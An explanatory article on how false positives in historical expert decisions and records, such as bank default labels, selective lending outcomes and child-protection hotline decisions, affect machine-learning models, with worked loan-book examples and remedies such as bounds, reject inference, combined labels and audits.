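# Training a model on past expert decisions that contain false positives

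## How wrong decisions become training labels

Banks, welfare offices, courts and hospitals use records of their past decisions to train models that advise on new cases. A bank's model scores loan applicants, for example, and a welfare office's model selects claims to investigate. Training treats the past decisions as correct, but some of them were wrong. A bank may have recorded a default when the borrower repaid the loan, or a welfare office may have recorded fraud when the claimant was honest. These errors are false positives in the records, meaning cases recorded as positive (default, fraud, disease) that were actually negative. Models also produce false positives when they predict a default that never happens, so it is always necessary to check whether the error is in the record or in the model's prediction.

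### Learning from past cases

Developers usually build models of this kind with supervised learning. They give a learning algorithm many past cases, each with a description and an answer, and the algorithm produces a function that returns an answer for a new description. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls the description an instance and the answer a label. When there are only two possible answers, such as default or no default, the task is binary classification.

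*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) uses a public lending dataset of 32,581 rows. Eleven columns describe the borrower and the loan, including age, income, home ownership, years in the job, and the loan's purpose, amount and interest rate. The twelfth column, loan_status, holds a 1 for a default and a 0 for anything else, and 7,108 rows have a 1. That column is the only information a model gets in training about how each loan turned out. Maurino remarks that developers often assume such data is of good quality and seldom examine it in depth.

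Training then searches the functions the algorithm can represent for one whose answers differ as rarely as possible from the labels in the table. Theorists often describe the source of labelled cases as an oracle that the algorithm consults. In Diochnos's account, an honest oracle draws a case from the population and returns it with the correct label. A faulty oracle returns some wrong labels. The basic search is the same with either, because the algorithm has only the labels to check its answers against.

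An imperfect oracle is a source of answers that developers treat as correct in training but that is sometimes wrong. Here it is an expert or an institution's records. The recorded label is what the file says about a case, and the true label is what was actually true of it, which often nobody observed. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) state in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that the whole field works on the assumption that labels accurately measure what the model is supposed to learn.

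Training a model on labels that come from people's judgements amounts to distilling those people. Distillation means fitting a model to reproduce a teacher's judgements. The teacher is often a larger model, but here it is a group of human experts, and the algorithm has access only to their past decisions. If loan officers misjudged a certain sort of borrower for years, a model that copies them faithfully will misjudge the same borrowers and still score well on the measure used in training. The records usually contain no second opinion. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of research on programs that learn by copying an expert, found that most studies consult the expert once per case and use that answer as the target. A loan file similarly has one status per loan.

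### A book of 10,000 loans

In a hypothetical loan book of 10,000 loans, 1,000 actually defaulted. The bank failed to record 5% of these defaults and wrongly recorded 5% of the good loans as defaults.

| | Recorded as default | Recorded as repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly defaulted | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Truly repaid | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The book contains only loans that the bank granted, since a refused applicant has no repayment to record.

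The errors are described by two label error rates. The first, *a*, is the share of truly negative cases recorded as positive (450 of 9,000, or 5%). The second, *b*, is the share of truly positive cases recorded as negative (50 of 1,000, also 5%). Theory usually requires that *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, as Diochnos notes. If they added up to exactly 1, a good loan would be just as likely as a bad one to be labeled a default, so the label would give no information about which loans were bad.

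Records that are 95% accurate overall can still be wrong about a large share of defaults. In the first column of the table, 450 of the 1,400 recorded defaults are false, which is 32%. The share is this high because good loans outnumber bad ones nine to one. A 5% error rate on the 9,000 good loans produces 450 false defaults, while there are only 1,000 true defaults to record. In the other column, only 50 of the 8,600 loans recorded as repaid are wrong, or 0.6%.

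In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are truly positive, the false share of the recorded positives is

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*p*].

For the loan book, the false share is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. With the same two error rates, only 5% of the recorded defaults would be false if half the loans had gone bad. If only 1% of cases were actually positive, as can happen in a search for fraud, the false share would be 84%. A bank can also use the formula to decide which errors to work on. Finding all 50 missed defaults would lower the false share only from 32% to 31%, while cutting *a* from 5% to 1% would lower it to 9%.

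The same table shows what happens when a developer treats an imperfect oracle as the truth. A model that returned the true label for all 10,000 loans would differ from the records on 500 of them, so a developer who graded it against the records would call it 95% accurate. A model that reproduced every record would score 100% but be wrong on 500 loans. Diochnos calls the rate of error against the truth *risk* and the rate of mismatch with the oracle's labels the *disagreement rate*. A developer who has only the bank's file can compute the disagreement rate but not the risk.

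### How a good loan comes to be marked as a default

Default is a legal category in banking, so the rules for it are written down, and we can use them to see where the 450 might come from. Under EU law, a bank must put a borrower in default if a material amount is more than 90 days past due, or if the bank judges that the borrower is unlikely to pay. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for the EU's bank supervisors, gives the details in its *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2017). The bank starts counting days when the borrower misses any payment of principal, interest or fees. Once the borrower meets the 90-day criterion, default is automatic, and with few exceptions staff may not overrule it.

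A mechanical rule can also record a default when the borrower did nothing wrong. The EBA calls these cases technical past due situations. The bank's data or systems may be in error, which includes mistakes by staff who carry out a standard process by hand. The borrower may have ordered a payment that the payment system carried out late or not at all. Or the bank may have been slow to credit a payment that arrived in time. For example, a borrower pays on day 88, the system records a default, and the payment reaches the right account on day 92. A fourth situation concerns purchased invoices. The EBA does not count any of these as defaults. It tells banks to correct them as fast as possible, and banks that estimate risk with their own models must also remove them from the data used for the estimates.

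So European regulators have long required banks to correct errors in this column. But the duty covers only the errors a bank has detected, and detection can take years. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that American Honda Finance, the carmaker's lending arm, had let customers defer payments on nearly 85,000 accounts during the pandemic and then reported those accounts to the credit bureaus as delinquent. For nearly 35,000 other accounts, the company correctly reported that the customer had paid, but later reported the opposite and was slow to correct the error. It had identified some of its reporting problems by April 2021 and left them unresolved for years. The company accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

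Most of these were marks for late payment, a step short of default. They still matter for training because credit bureaus pass their records on to other lenders. One of the eleven descriptive columns in Maurino's dataset records whether the credit bureau has a past default on file. A false record can therefore become the label in one lender's table and part of the same person's description in another's. Some of Honda's errors would have been easy to find by checking one column against another, such as the accounts that a coding problem listed as delinquent with a balance of zero. A deferred account wrongly marked delinquent is harder to find because it looks like any other delinquent account.

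Bankers disputed what should count as a technical error. The EBA's wording, which it kept despite the objections, covers data and system errors *of the institution*, meaning the bank. ESBG's *Response to consultation on Guidelines on the application of the definition*, from the European savings banks' association, argued that a false default can just as well start in the customer's data system, and that larger customers are likely to have more long delays with no financial cause. A separate *Response to consultation on Guidelines on the application of the definition*, from another respondent, predicted that if customers' errors count as defaults, a model of default among large companies will become a model of faults in their data and payment systems, and the best predictor of "default" will be company size. The respondent wanted a looser rule, so the prediction deserves some caution, but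 the mechanism is sound, because the algorithm finds whatever predicts the label, whether that is insolvency or a badly run accounts department.

In May 2026 the EBA relaxed its default rules for purchased invoices. In factoring, a company sells its unpaid invoices to a bank, which then waits for the company's customers to pay. Suppose a supermarket has a new invoice due each week and pays every one 45 days late. Some invoice is always overdue, so the bank's count for the supermarket as a whole can reach 90 days, although no single invoice is more than 45 days late. Under the 2017 text, the bank could treat this as a technical matter only if no invoice was more than 30 days late, so the supermarket would have been in default. The EBA raised that limit to 90 days, so the supermarket would no longer be in default. The EBA (2026) explained that the change reduces the risk of incorrect default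 classifications. The new limit has applied since 19 October 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026).

The supermarket behaves the same before and after that date, and only its label changes. A training file that spans the change mixes two meanings of "default" in one column. The EBA faced the same problem when its 2017 guidelines came in, and told banks with their own models to relabel their historical data where they could and to add a safety margin to their estimates for the remaining distortion.

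### False by which definition?

The EBA conceded that its old rule on factoring risked producing false defaults, but it took the opposite view on restructured debt. When a bank eases a loan's terms because the borrower is in difficulty, it has to compare the net present value of the payments it expected under the old contract (their worth today after discounting for the wait) with the net present value under the new terms, discounted at the loan's original interest rate. If the new value is more than 1% below the old one, the loan is in default.

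The 1% threshold is low. A bank that waives a year's interest on a €10,000 loan at 4% gives up about €400, or 4%, and must record a default even if the borrower repays the whole €10,000 on time. If the bank had instead spread the repayments over a longer period at the same rate, it would have lost nothing in present value, and this test would not have put the loan in default. EU legislators asked the EBA to consider more flexibility because they worried that the prospect of an "unwarranted" default label might discourage banks from helping customers who could recover.

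The EBA considered a 5% threshold and rejected it. In its *Guidelines on amending Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2026), it argues that the 1% rule misclassifies no loans. In its view, every loan the rule catches is a "true" default by nature because the bank has already suffered a loss, and a high recovery rate later would not change that. The EBA adds that a 5% threshold would be inconsistent with the 1% threshold most countries apply to late payments, and that banks could use the difference to delay recognising bad loans.

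This is a reasonable argument about bank capital, but it is close to circular as evidence that the labels are right, since it takes default to mean a loss of present value and then observes that loans with such a loss are defaults. For a lender who wants to know which applicants will fail to repay, the borrower with the interest holiday who repaid everything is a false positive in the records. A loan in default because of a restructuring must also keep that label for at least a year. The EBA considered a shorter period for some loans and decided against it.

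Deciding whether the 1% test applies also takes judgement. It applies only if the borrower is in or heading for financial difficulty and the bank made the concession for that reason. If the bank eased the terms to keep a good customer, the test may not apply. Two loan officers can read the same file differently on this point, so one may record a default where the other would not.

The 450 false defaults in the loan book are false if a default means a failure to repay. If 100 of them were borrowers who had an interest holiday and then repaid in full, the EBA would count those 100 as true defaults, and *a* would fall even though no record had changed. Nobody can state an error rate for labels without first deciding what the label is meant to record.

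### Random, systematic and shared error

Two loan books with the same *a* and *b* can still differ greatly as training data, because it matters which loans are mislabeled.

A **random error** is equally likely for every case with the same true label. For example, a clerk's typing slips might record one good loan in twenty as a default, regardless of the branch, the amount or the borrower. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls this class-conditional noise. Diochnos reserves "random classification noise" for the narrower case in which good and bad loans also share one error rate, as they do in the loan book. Random errors can skew the overall rate of a yes-or-no label when one answer is much more common than the other. In the loan book's records, the default rate is 14% when the true rate is 10%, even though the error rate is the same for good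 and bad loans. Such data are an exception to the common view that random errors are harmless on balance. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), for instance, describes them as scatter that does not push the labels consistently in any direction.

A **systematic error** is one whose probability depends on features of the case, such as the branch, the group or the type of loan. Suppose the 10,000 loans come from ten branches, each with 900 good loans and 100 bad ones, and all 450 false defaults come from one branch that credits payments late. Over the whole book *a* is still 5%, but in that branch it is 50%. Of that branch's 545 recorded defaults, 450 are false, while the other nine branches have no false defaults. An algorithm trained on data that includes the branch will learn that it is a strong predictor of recorded default. Honda's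 deferred accounts are a real example, because the error affected customers who had asked for relief. Expert judgement also tends to be wrong more often for some kinds of case than others. Diochnos gives the example of cases near the boundary between the two classes, which look alike but belong on different sides and are hard for anyone to label correctly.

A **shared error** is a mistake that most experts make in the same way, so comparing their decisions does not reveal it. Suppose three loan officers learned from the same manual, which treats every interest holiday as a default. When they review a borrower who had a holiday and then repaid in full, all three write "default". Chew and colleagues attribute labelling error to the difficulty of the case, the labeller's lasting habits, and passing causes such as fatigue. Difficult cases can mislead even skilled, attentive people, and shared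 training can mislead a whole department. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measures of agreement between annotators, warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree strongly and amplify their shared biases.

Shared error also makes it less useful to ask more experts. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* recommends collecting several labels per case and taking the majority, to reduce the effect of expert error. Suppose three officers each wrongly mark 5% of good loans as defaults. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on only 0.7% of the good loans, and the majority vote reduces the 450 false defaults to about 65. If they all make the same mistakes because they follow the same manual, all 450 remain.

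## Choosing between the expert's decision and the later outcome

A developer can train a lending model on the loan officer's decision (grant or refuse) or on the later outcome (repayment or default). The loan book in our invented example so far covers only granted loans. To compare the two labels, we add 2,000 refused applicants, of whom 1,600 would have repaid.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
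|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,600 | 1,400 | 12,000 |

The bank knows that it refused 2,000 people, but it cannot know how they divide between the two columns.

### What each label gets wrong

An advantage of the expert's decision is that it is available for all 12,000 applicants. But if the developer labels every refused applicant "would default", 1,600 of these 2,000 positive labels (80%) are false. The label error rates are 15% for *a* (1,600 of the 10,600 people who would repay) and 71% for *b* (1,000 of the 1,400 who would default). The labels match the truth for 78% of applicants, whereas labeling every applicant "would repay" would match it for 88%.

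The officers still had some skill, since the people they refused would have defaulted twice as often as the people they accepted. A refusal can also be right when the applicant would probably have repaid. If the bank loses money on any group in which more than 15% default, an officer is right to refuse a group in which 20% would. A model trained on decisions therefore learns the bank's lending policy, along with the officers' mistakes in applying it. If the bank tightened its policy in a recession, similar applicants could have different labels depending on when they applied.

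The outcome can prove an officer wrong. But the loan book contains recording errors, outcomes are missing for refused applicants, and the outcome may measure something narrower than what the institution cares about.

Errors in the recorded outcome are also easier to find than errors in the expert's decision. If a loan is wrongly recorded as a default, an auditor can find the missing payments by comparing the borrower's bank statement with the bank's ledger. The bank's file has no such evidence of a false refusal, because the applicant never had a loan to repay. Even if the bank reviewed all 10,000 loans and corrected all 500 recording errors, it would not identify any of the 1,600 good applicants it refused.

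### Tracing the errors with a causal diagram

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to identify which of these problems a label has. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the diagram, the expert's decision depends on both the features available to the model, such as income, and information that only the expert has, such as an impression from an interview. The diagram also separates the true outcome that the expert cares about from the recorded outcome that stands in for it.

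Measurement error is a systematic gap between the true outcome and the recorded one. For example, a branch that credits payments late records false defaults. An accurate label can also measure the wrong thing. Courts, for instance, record who is arrested again when they want to know who commits another crime, and developers have used the cost of a patient's care to represent medical need. Measurement error can occur in any task, including one in which the decision doesn't affect the outcome, such as judging whether an online comment is toxic.

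Other problems arise only when the decision affects the outcome. For example, a visit from a social worker may prevent the harm that the office wants to predict. Suppose half the children in one group of families would come to harm without a visit, and a visit cuts this to 10%. In another group, 30% would come to harm with or without a visit. If the office visits every family, it will record harm to 10% of the children in the first group and 30% in the second. A model trained on these records would rank the second group as more urgent, although visits help only the first. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and co-authors showing that such training understates the risk for the high-risk people who respond best to help. The office needs to know what would happen without a visit, whereas a bank needs to know what would happen if it granted the loan.

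The decision can also determine whose outcome anyone sees. If officers refused most applicants from one district, the model has few repayment outcomes from there to learn from. A developer can partly correct for this by giving those few more weight, provided that the file contains the features the officers used. The correction fails if there is confounding, meaning that the officers relied on something outside the file that also affects repayment, such as a remark about a coming job loss. Two applicants may then look identical in the data even though the officer had a good reason to accept only one.

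Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment devised by Chouldechova and co-authors. The developer imagines a model that predicts the chosen label perfectly and asks what worries remain. (Here "oracle" means this perfect model, not the imperfect oracle that supplies training labels.) A perfect model of the bank's decisions would turn away the same 1,600 good applicants, and a perfect model of recorded default would reproduce the 450 false defaults.

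### What selective labels do to a model

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases the expert decided one way. A model trained on granted loans estimates the chance of default for applicants the bank would accept. In the loan book that chance averages 10%, compared with 11.7% for all applicants and 20% for those the bank refused. Applying the model to all applicants therefore produces a small error overall but a large one for refused applicants, the group the bank most needs advice about if it wants to know whether its refusals are sensible.

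The problem can grow when a bank retrains its model on customers that an earlier version chose. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this with lending data from Taiwan, China and the United States. Their simulated bank starts with a random sample of customers. In each later round, it draws new applicants at random, lends to those the current model predicts will repay, adds them to its data and retrains. They also trained a comparison model on everyone drawn, including those the bank would have refused.

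The bank's model became less accurate over time in almost every setting. Yet its recall, the share of good applicants the model accepts, rose markedly. Its precision, the share of accepted applicants who repay, held steady or improved slightly, so an observer at the bank would have concluded that the system was getting better.

Measured recall rises even if the model does not improve, because the bank never learns which of the refused applicants were good. Suppose the first batch contains 1,000 good applicants and the model would accept 700 of them, so recall is 70%. Later rounds add 2,300 good applicants whom the model accepted, but none whom it wrongly refused. Measured recall is then 3,000 out of 3,300, or 91%.

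### Guessing the missing outcomes

A bank that is still making loans can collect some of the missing labels by lending to a few people it would normally refuse. If it picked 200 of the 2,000 refused applicants at random, it could expect about 40 defaults, and its estimate of the group's default rate would usually be within six percentage points of the true 20%. This method needs no assumption about why officers refuse people, but the bank has to pay for the defaults. A developer who has only an old file must use methods that rely on assumptions in place of the missing data.

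Lenders use the term "reject inference" for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. Scarone and Baeza-Yates mention it as a remedy but did not test it. In a simple version, the developer trains a model on the granted loans, uses it to predict outcomes for the refused applicants, adds these predictions to the training data and retrains. The method assumes that people with the same recorded features would default equally often whether or not the bank accepted them.

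Suppose the granted and refused applicants in the loan book look the same on file because the officers relied on interviews. Reject inference would then estimate a 10% default rate for the refused applicants, or 200 defaults, when the correct number is 400. Retraining on these estimates would not expose the error, because they already agree with the model that produced them.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) deals with records in which missing outcomes are entered as negative ones. Hospitals often record untested patients as free of a disease. A welfare office does much the same if it treats every claim it never investigated as honest. When doctors test one group less often than another, a model trained on these records will underestimate illness in the less-tested group.

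Their method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing missing labels and refitting the model to the guesses. It starts with a model of illness trained on tested patients and a separate model of each patient's chance of getting a test. Tested patients keep their real labels. Each untested patient gets a pseudo-label, which is the illness model's current estimate, for example 40%. The method then refits the illness model to minimise

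*L*(*q*, *y*) + *q* · *L*(*r*, *y* · *t*),

where *q* is the real label or pseudo-label, *y* the new estimate of illness, *r* the recorded label, *t* the estimated chance of a test, and *L* a standard penalty for a wrong probability. The first term keeps the new estimate close to the pseudo-label. The second treats a recorded negative as stronger evidence of health where tests were common. For an untested patient with a pseudo-label of 40%, the best new estimate is about 30% if *t* was 90%, but 39% if *t* was only 10%.

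The method assumes that the recorded features are enough to predict illness, and that a patient's group affects the chance of a test but has no further effect on illness. It also requires the chance of a test, *t*, to be above zero. Where *t* is zero, the second term has no effect, and the data contain no comparable patients for the model to learn from.

In a simulation in which a quarter of people got the test, Chang and Wiens measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one (0.5 is guesswork). Their method reached a median of 0.787, against 0.657 for a model that treated the recorded labels as correct. Dropping the untested people did better, at 0.815, but was less dependable. When the researchers varied the link between features and illness, the lowest AUC was 0.623 for dropping the untested people and 0.768 for their own method.

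The researchers also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of these patients had received the relevant test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to invented testing policies. Their method's median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels, though neither ranked patients well. Three of the eight methods they compared it with had a smaller performance gap between Black and White patients than theirs did.

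### Comparing lenient and strict officers

Officers differ in strictness, so an applicant whom one officer refused might have got a loan from another. If applicants are assigned to officers at random, the lenient officer's files show how some of the applicants the strict officer refused would have behaved. Kleinberg and co-authors compared bail judges in this way. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out what such comparisons can establish and how to train a model on them.

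Suppose all 12,000 applicants in the loan book look alike on file, and the bank assigns them at random to two officers. This example ignores the recording errors for now.

| | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Loans granted | 5,400 | 4,600 |
| Defaults on those loans | 560 | 440 |

The lenient officer granted 800 more loans and had 120 more defaults. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives a default rate of 15%. This is the two-officer version of the formula that Chen and colleagues use to estimate the default rate of *all* applicants with a given file. Here the estimate is higher than the true rate of 11.7% because the 800 extra loans went to borderline applicants, who are riskier than average.

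The formula gives the right answer only if it is also true that, among applicants with the same file, any unrecorded facts that affect how much the officers disagree are unrelated to the risk of default. This holds if the file contains everything relevant to repayment, or if the officers' private information about an applicant changes every officer's chance of approving the applicant by the same amount. Chen and colleagues consider such conditions often implausible in practice, even when officers are assigned completely at random.

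Without the condition, the developer can still calculate a range for the default rate. The lenient officer's loans produced 560 defaults, so the rate among that officer's 6,000 applicants is between 9.3%, if none of the 600 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 19.3%, if all of them would have. The strict officer's figures give a wider range, from 7.3% to 30.7%. Since random assignment gives both officers the same mix of applicants, the true rate must lie in both ranges, and so between 9.3% and 19.3%. Pooling all 12,000 applicants without separating them by officer would give a range of 8.3% to 25%.

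Chen and colleagues then train a model to do as well as possible in the worst case the ranges allow. A range of 9.3% to 19.3% lies well below one half, so training pushes the model firmly towards predicting repayment. If the range for another kind of applicant were 20% to 90%, training would push it towards predicting default, but with about a quarter of the weight, because either answer could be wrong.

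The researchers tested the method on 10,459 approved home loans by inventing ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of loans the officers would have refused. Models trained on ranges were more accurate than models trained only on the visible outcomes, and the advantage grew as the officers relied more on information missing from the file. The ranges even beat the exact formula when its condition held, perhaps because dividing by a small difference between officers gives unstable estimates. The test shows that the method can recover outcomes the researchers hid, but a real bank had approved all of these loans, and people whom real officers refuse may differ more from those they accept.

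### Working with bounds

Ranges of this kind are called bounds. They are attractive mainly because they do not require a theory of why the expert refused anyone, but they assume that the observed outcomes are correct. Replacing the 1,000 true defaults with the 1,400 recorded in the loan book changes the pooled range to 11.7% to 28.3%. The true rate, 1,400 out of 12,000, is then exactly at the lower edge, so one more false default in the records would have put it outside the range.

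Even a wide range can be enough to show which of two models is better. Suppose the models give different answers for only 100 of the 2,000 refused applicants, and one makes 300 fewer errors on the granted loans. That model must make fewer errors over all 12,000 applicants. The missing outcomes can change the difference by at most 100, because where the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong.

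*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Regulators often ask whether an institution could replace its model with one that is equally accurate and less harmful to a protected group. The answer depends partly on unobserved outcomes, and a comparison of two models must assume the same missing outcomes for both. Liu and colleagues derive a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current model among the best available trade-offs. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

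This result applies when the regulator measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of favourable decisions are. For other measures, Liu and colleagues rely on the assumption behind reject inference, that people with the same recorded features have the same outcomes whether or not the outcomes were observed. This assumption gives them exact estimates instead of ranges. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and they are still preparing software and applications to real data.

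### Combining both labels on a child-protection hotline

The remedies so far assume that the developer would use the outcome as the label if it were complete. On a child-protection hotline, even a complete set of outcomes would leave out much of what the experts look for. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives about 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and the county has the staff to investigate roughly 40% of them. A model helps the call workers by predicting whether the authorities will take the child into care.

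The county chose placement in care because it is serious and depends less on one person's quirks than other outcomes do. But many children at risk never go into care. For example, a child can stay at home if the family gets help with addiction and the help works. If call workers started to focus on the risk of placement alone, which is what the model predicts, the county would investigate mainly families it was likely to separate, and might miss those whom early support would help most. Families might also come to see the agency as an adversary.

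Call workers consider these other risks, so their past decisions contain information that the placement label lacks, but the decisions also contain mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore propose training the model on the experts' decisions where the experts agree with one another and on outcomes everywhere else.

**Inferring agreement from single decisions.** Only one worker handles each call, so the researchers can't compare different workers' decisions on it. Instead, they train a model to predict the worker's decision from the county's data, then look for calls on which it predicts one of the two decisions with at least 95% probability. If the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match actual frequencies, workers make that decision in at least 95% of such calls. If calls are also randomly assigned to workers, this would show that different workers agree.

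But workers have regular shifts, and different kinds of call come in at night and at weekends. If one person handles nearly all the calls of a certain kind, a confident prediction may reflect only that person's habits. The researchers check for this with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if training gave slightly more weight to certain cases. The influence of worker *h* on the prediction for call *x* is

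−(1/*n*) · *g*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *s*,

where *n* is the number of calls that *h* handled. The vector *s* adds up the directions in which those calls pull the model's parameters. The matrix *H*, which describes the curvature of the training loss, converts that pull into the shift that retraining would produce. Finally, *g*(*x*) converts the shift into a change in the predicted probability for *x*. The formula saves the researchers from retraining the model once for every worker.

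A confident prediction counts as agreement if the influence on it is spread over several workers and at least 80% of that influence pushes towards the predicted decision. To measure the spread, the researchers rank workers from most to least influential and take the average rank, weighted by influence. This average is 1 if a single worker has all the influence, and it must be more than 4. A prediction also qualifies if no worker has more than a negligible influence on it. Either way, the worker's actual decision must match the prediction.

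The combined label is the worker's decision for calls that pass these checks and the observed outcome for all others. The developer then trains an ordinary model on this label. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined label is, on average, at least as close to the true aim as the outcome label, provided that the decision is at least as accurate as the outcome on the calls where experts agree. No one can check that condition from the data, because the true aim isn't recorded there.

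The combined label also covers cases that the other remedies cannot. If every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, there are no outcomes to learn from, but the developer can still use the unanimous refusal as a label. A developer can also choose to copy only one kind of agreement, for example when experts consistently investigate, and ignore agreement in the other direction.

The researchers used 46,544 hotline calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model, with more than 800 variables about the people involved. The outcome label recorded whether the child went into care within 730 days. They kept two other outcomes out of training as a check: whether the investigating social worker substantiated the allegation, and whether the county offered the family services.

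They then looked at the quarter of investigated calls that each model scored highest. The model trained on placement was good at finding placements but failed to prioritise many families with substantiated allegations or a need for services. The model trained on workers' decisions showed the opposite pattern. The model trained on the combined label did considerably better than the placement model on substantiation and services, and about as well on placement. These results held for both neural networks and logistic regression, a simpler method that public agencies often prefer.

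This is good evidence that placement alone is too narrow, since neither check was in the training data. It is weaker evidence about children's actual safety. Substantiation is a judgement by a social worker, who may share the call workers' assumptions. The check also covers only investigated calls, because the others have no outcomes.

The researchers also looked for signs that the workers' decisions had brought racial bias into the model. Calls involving at least one Black child made up 40.5% of all calls. Among the highest-scoring quarter of calls, they made up 48.8% under the placement model, 50.0% under the combined model and 51.9% under the model of workers' decisions. The combined label changed the racial mix little. These shares are not enough to judge whether any of the models is fair, because that also depends on how many children in each group were truly at risk.

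### When the experts agree and are wrong

To test how well the method works with bad experts, De-Arteaga and colleagues needed cases with a known true label. They took vital signs from real emergency-room records and simulated 20 staff deciding which patients get priority. In the simulation, patients need priority if they will be admitted to hospital, are over 65 or are in severe pain. The outcome label is too narrow, like placement, because it records only hospital admission.

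When the simulated staff judged most patients well but one group badly, a model trained only on their decisions had an AUC between 0.425 and 0.547, about as good as guessing or worse. A model trained on outcomes reached 0.796. A model trained on the combined label reached about 0.86 in every version, because that label included the decisions on which staff reliably agreed and left out the erratic ones.

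The researchers then made the staff biased against women, with these results for AUC:

| Simulated bias | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the staff deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All staff deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One person sees 95% of women and denies priority to all of them | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
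| All staff deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method resists a bias that only some experts have. It also resists a bias they all share, unless that bias determines the decision in nearly every case. The influence check matters most when one expert sees almost all the women. When the researchers relaxed the check to require only 10% of the influence to push towards the predicted decision, the combined model's AUC fell from about 0.80 to 0.596.

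In the last row the staff are unanimous, so their decisions pass every check and the model learns their bias. The three loan officers who used the same manual shared an error in the same way. The researchers suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after adding the experts' labels. In the last scenario, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the others. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove bias, because a better label may also change selection rates.

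Outcomes are a poorer safeguard when the experts' decisions also determine which outcomes are visible. The researchers repeated the simulations with outcomes visible only for patients who got priority. When all staff denied priority to all women, no woman's outcome was visible, and the AUC of the model trained on outcomes fell from 0.795 to 0.695. The combined model's AUC was 0.594.

A bank runs the same risk with its refusals. Suppose every officer would refuse 1,000 of the 2,000 refused applicants in the loan book, and 80% of those 1,000 would have repaid, the same share as among all 2,000. If the developer uses the officers' agreement as the label, all 1,000 are labeled bad risks, and 800 of those labels are false positives. That is more than the 450 false defaults already in the records, and the bank has no payments from these applicants that it could use to correct the labels.

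## Measuring how many labels are wrong

Because the 10,000 granted loans left payment records, the bank can measure its label error rates by going back to some of the files.

It cannot work out the rates from the recorded labels alone. If errors are random, a type of loan with a true default rate of *p* has a recorded default rate of

*r* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

In the invented loan book, both error rates are 5%, so loans that truly default 2% of the time have a recorded rate of 6.8%, and loans that truly default 30% of the time have a recorded rate of 32%. But a bank with perfect records, whose loans truly defaulted 6.8% and 32% of the time, would have an identical file. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. Without further assumptions, different error rates combined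 with different true patterns can produce the same records.

Zhang and colleagues then make the rates recoverable by assuming that errors are random and that the true default rate follows a logistic curve, approaching 0% for the safest borrowers and 100% for the riskiest. If the recorded default rate levels off at 5% among the safest borrowers, then under these assumptions that 5% must be *a*. Similarly, a ceiling of 95% among the riskiest would give *b*. But if the safest borrowers actually default 5% of the time, the method will count real defaults as errors. And few loan books contain borrowers risky enough to show the ceiling, because banks refuse them.

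### Running an audit

An audit replaces such assumptions with evidence. The auditor starts by writing down what counts as a default, including how to treat a borrower who had an interest holiday and then repaid in full.

The auditor then draws two random samples, one from the 1,400 recorded defaults and one from the 8,600 loans recorded as repaid. Suppose the bank can review 800 loans and takes 400 from each group. A single random sample of 800 from all 10,000 loans would contain only about 112 recorded defaults, and the estimate of the share of them that are false would have a margin of error of 8.6 percentage points. With 400 recorded defaults, the margin is 4.6 points.

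Next, the auditor shuffles the two samples together and removes the recorded label from every file, along with anything that reveals it, such as a default code or a collections letter. If reviewers can see the old label and are swayed by it, the audit will undercount errors. Reviewers should work from the contract, the dates and amounts of the payments, and the borrower's bank statements.

Two people review each file separately, and a senior reviewer or a panel settles any disagreement about the label (adjudication). Reviewers also need the option to answer "cannot tell". If they give that answer for 20 of the 400 recorded defaults, the auditor should report the share of these labels that are false as a range five percentage points wide, before any sampling error, rather than guess.

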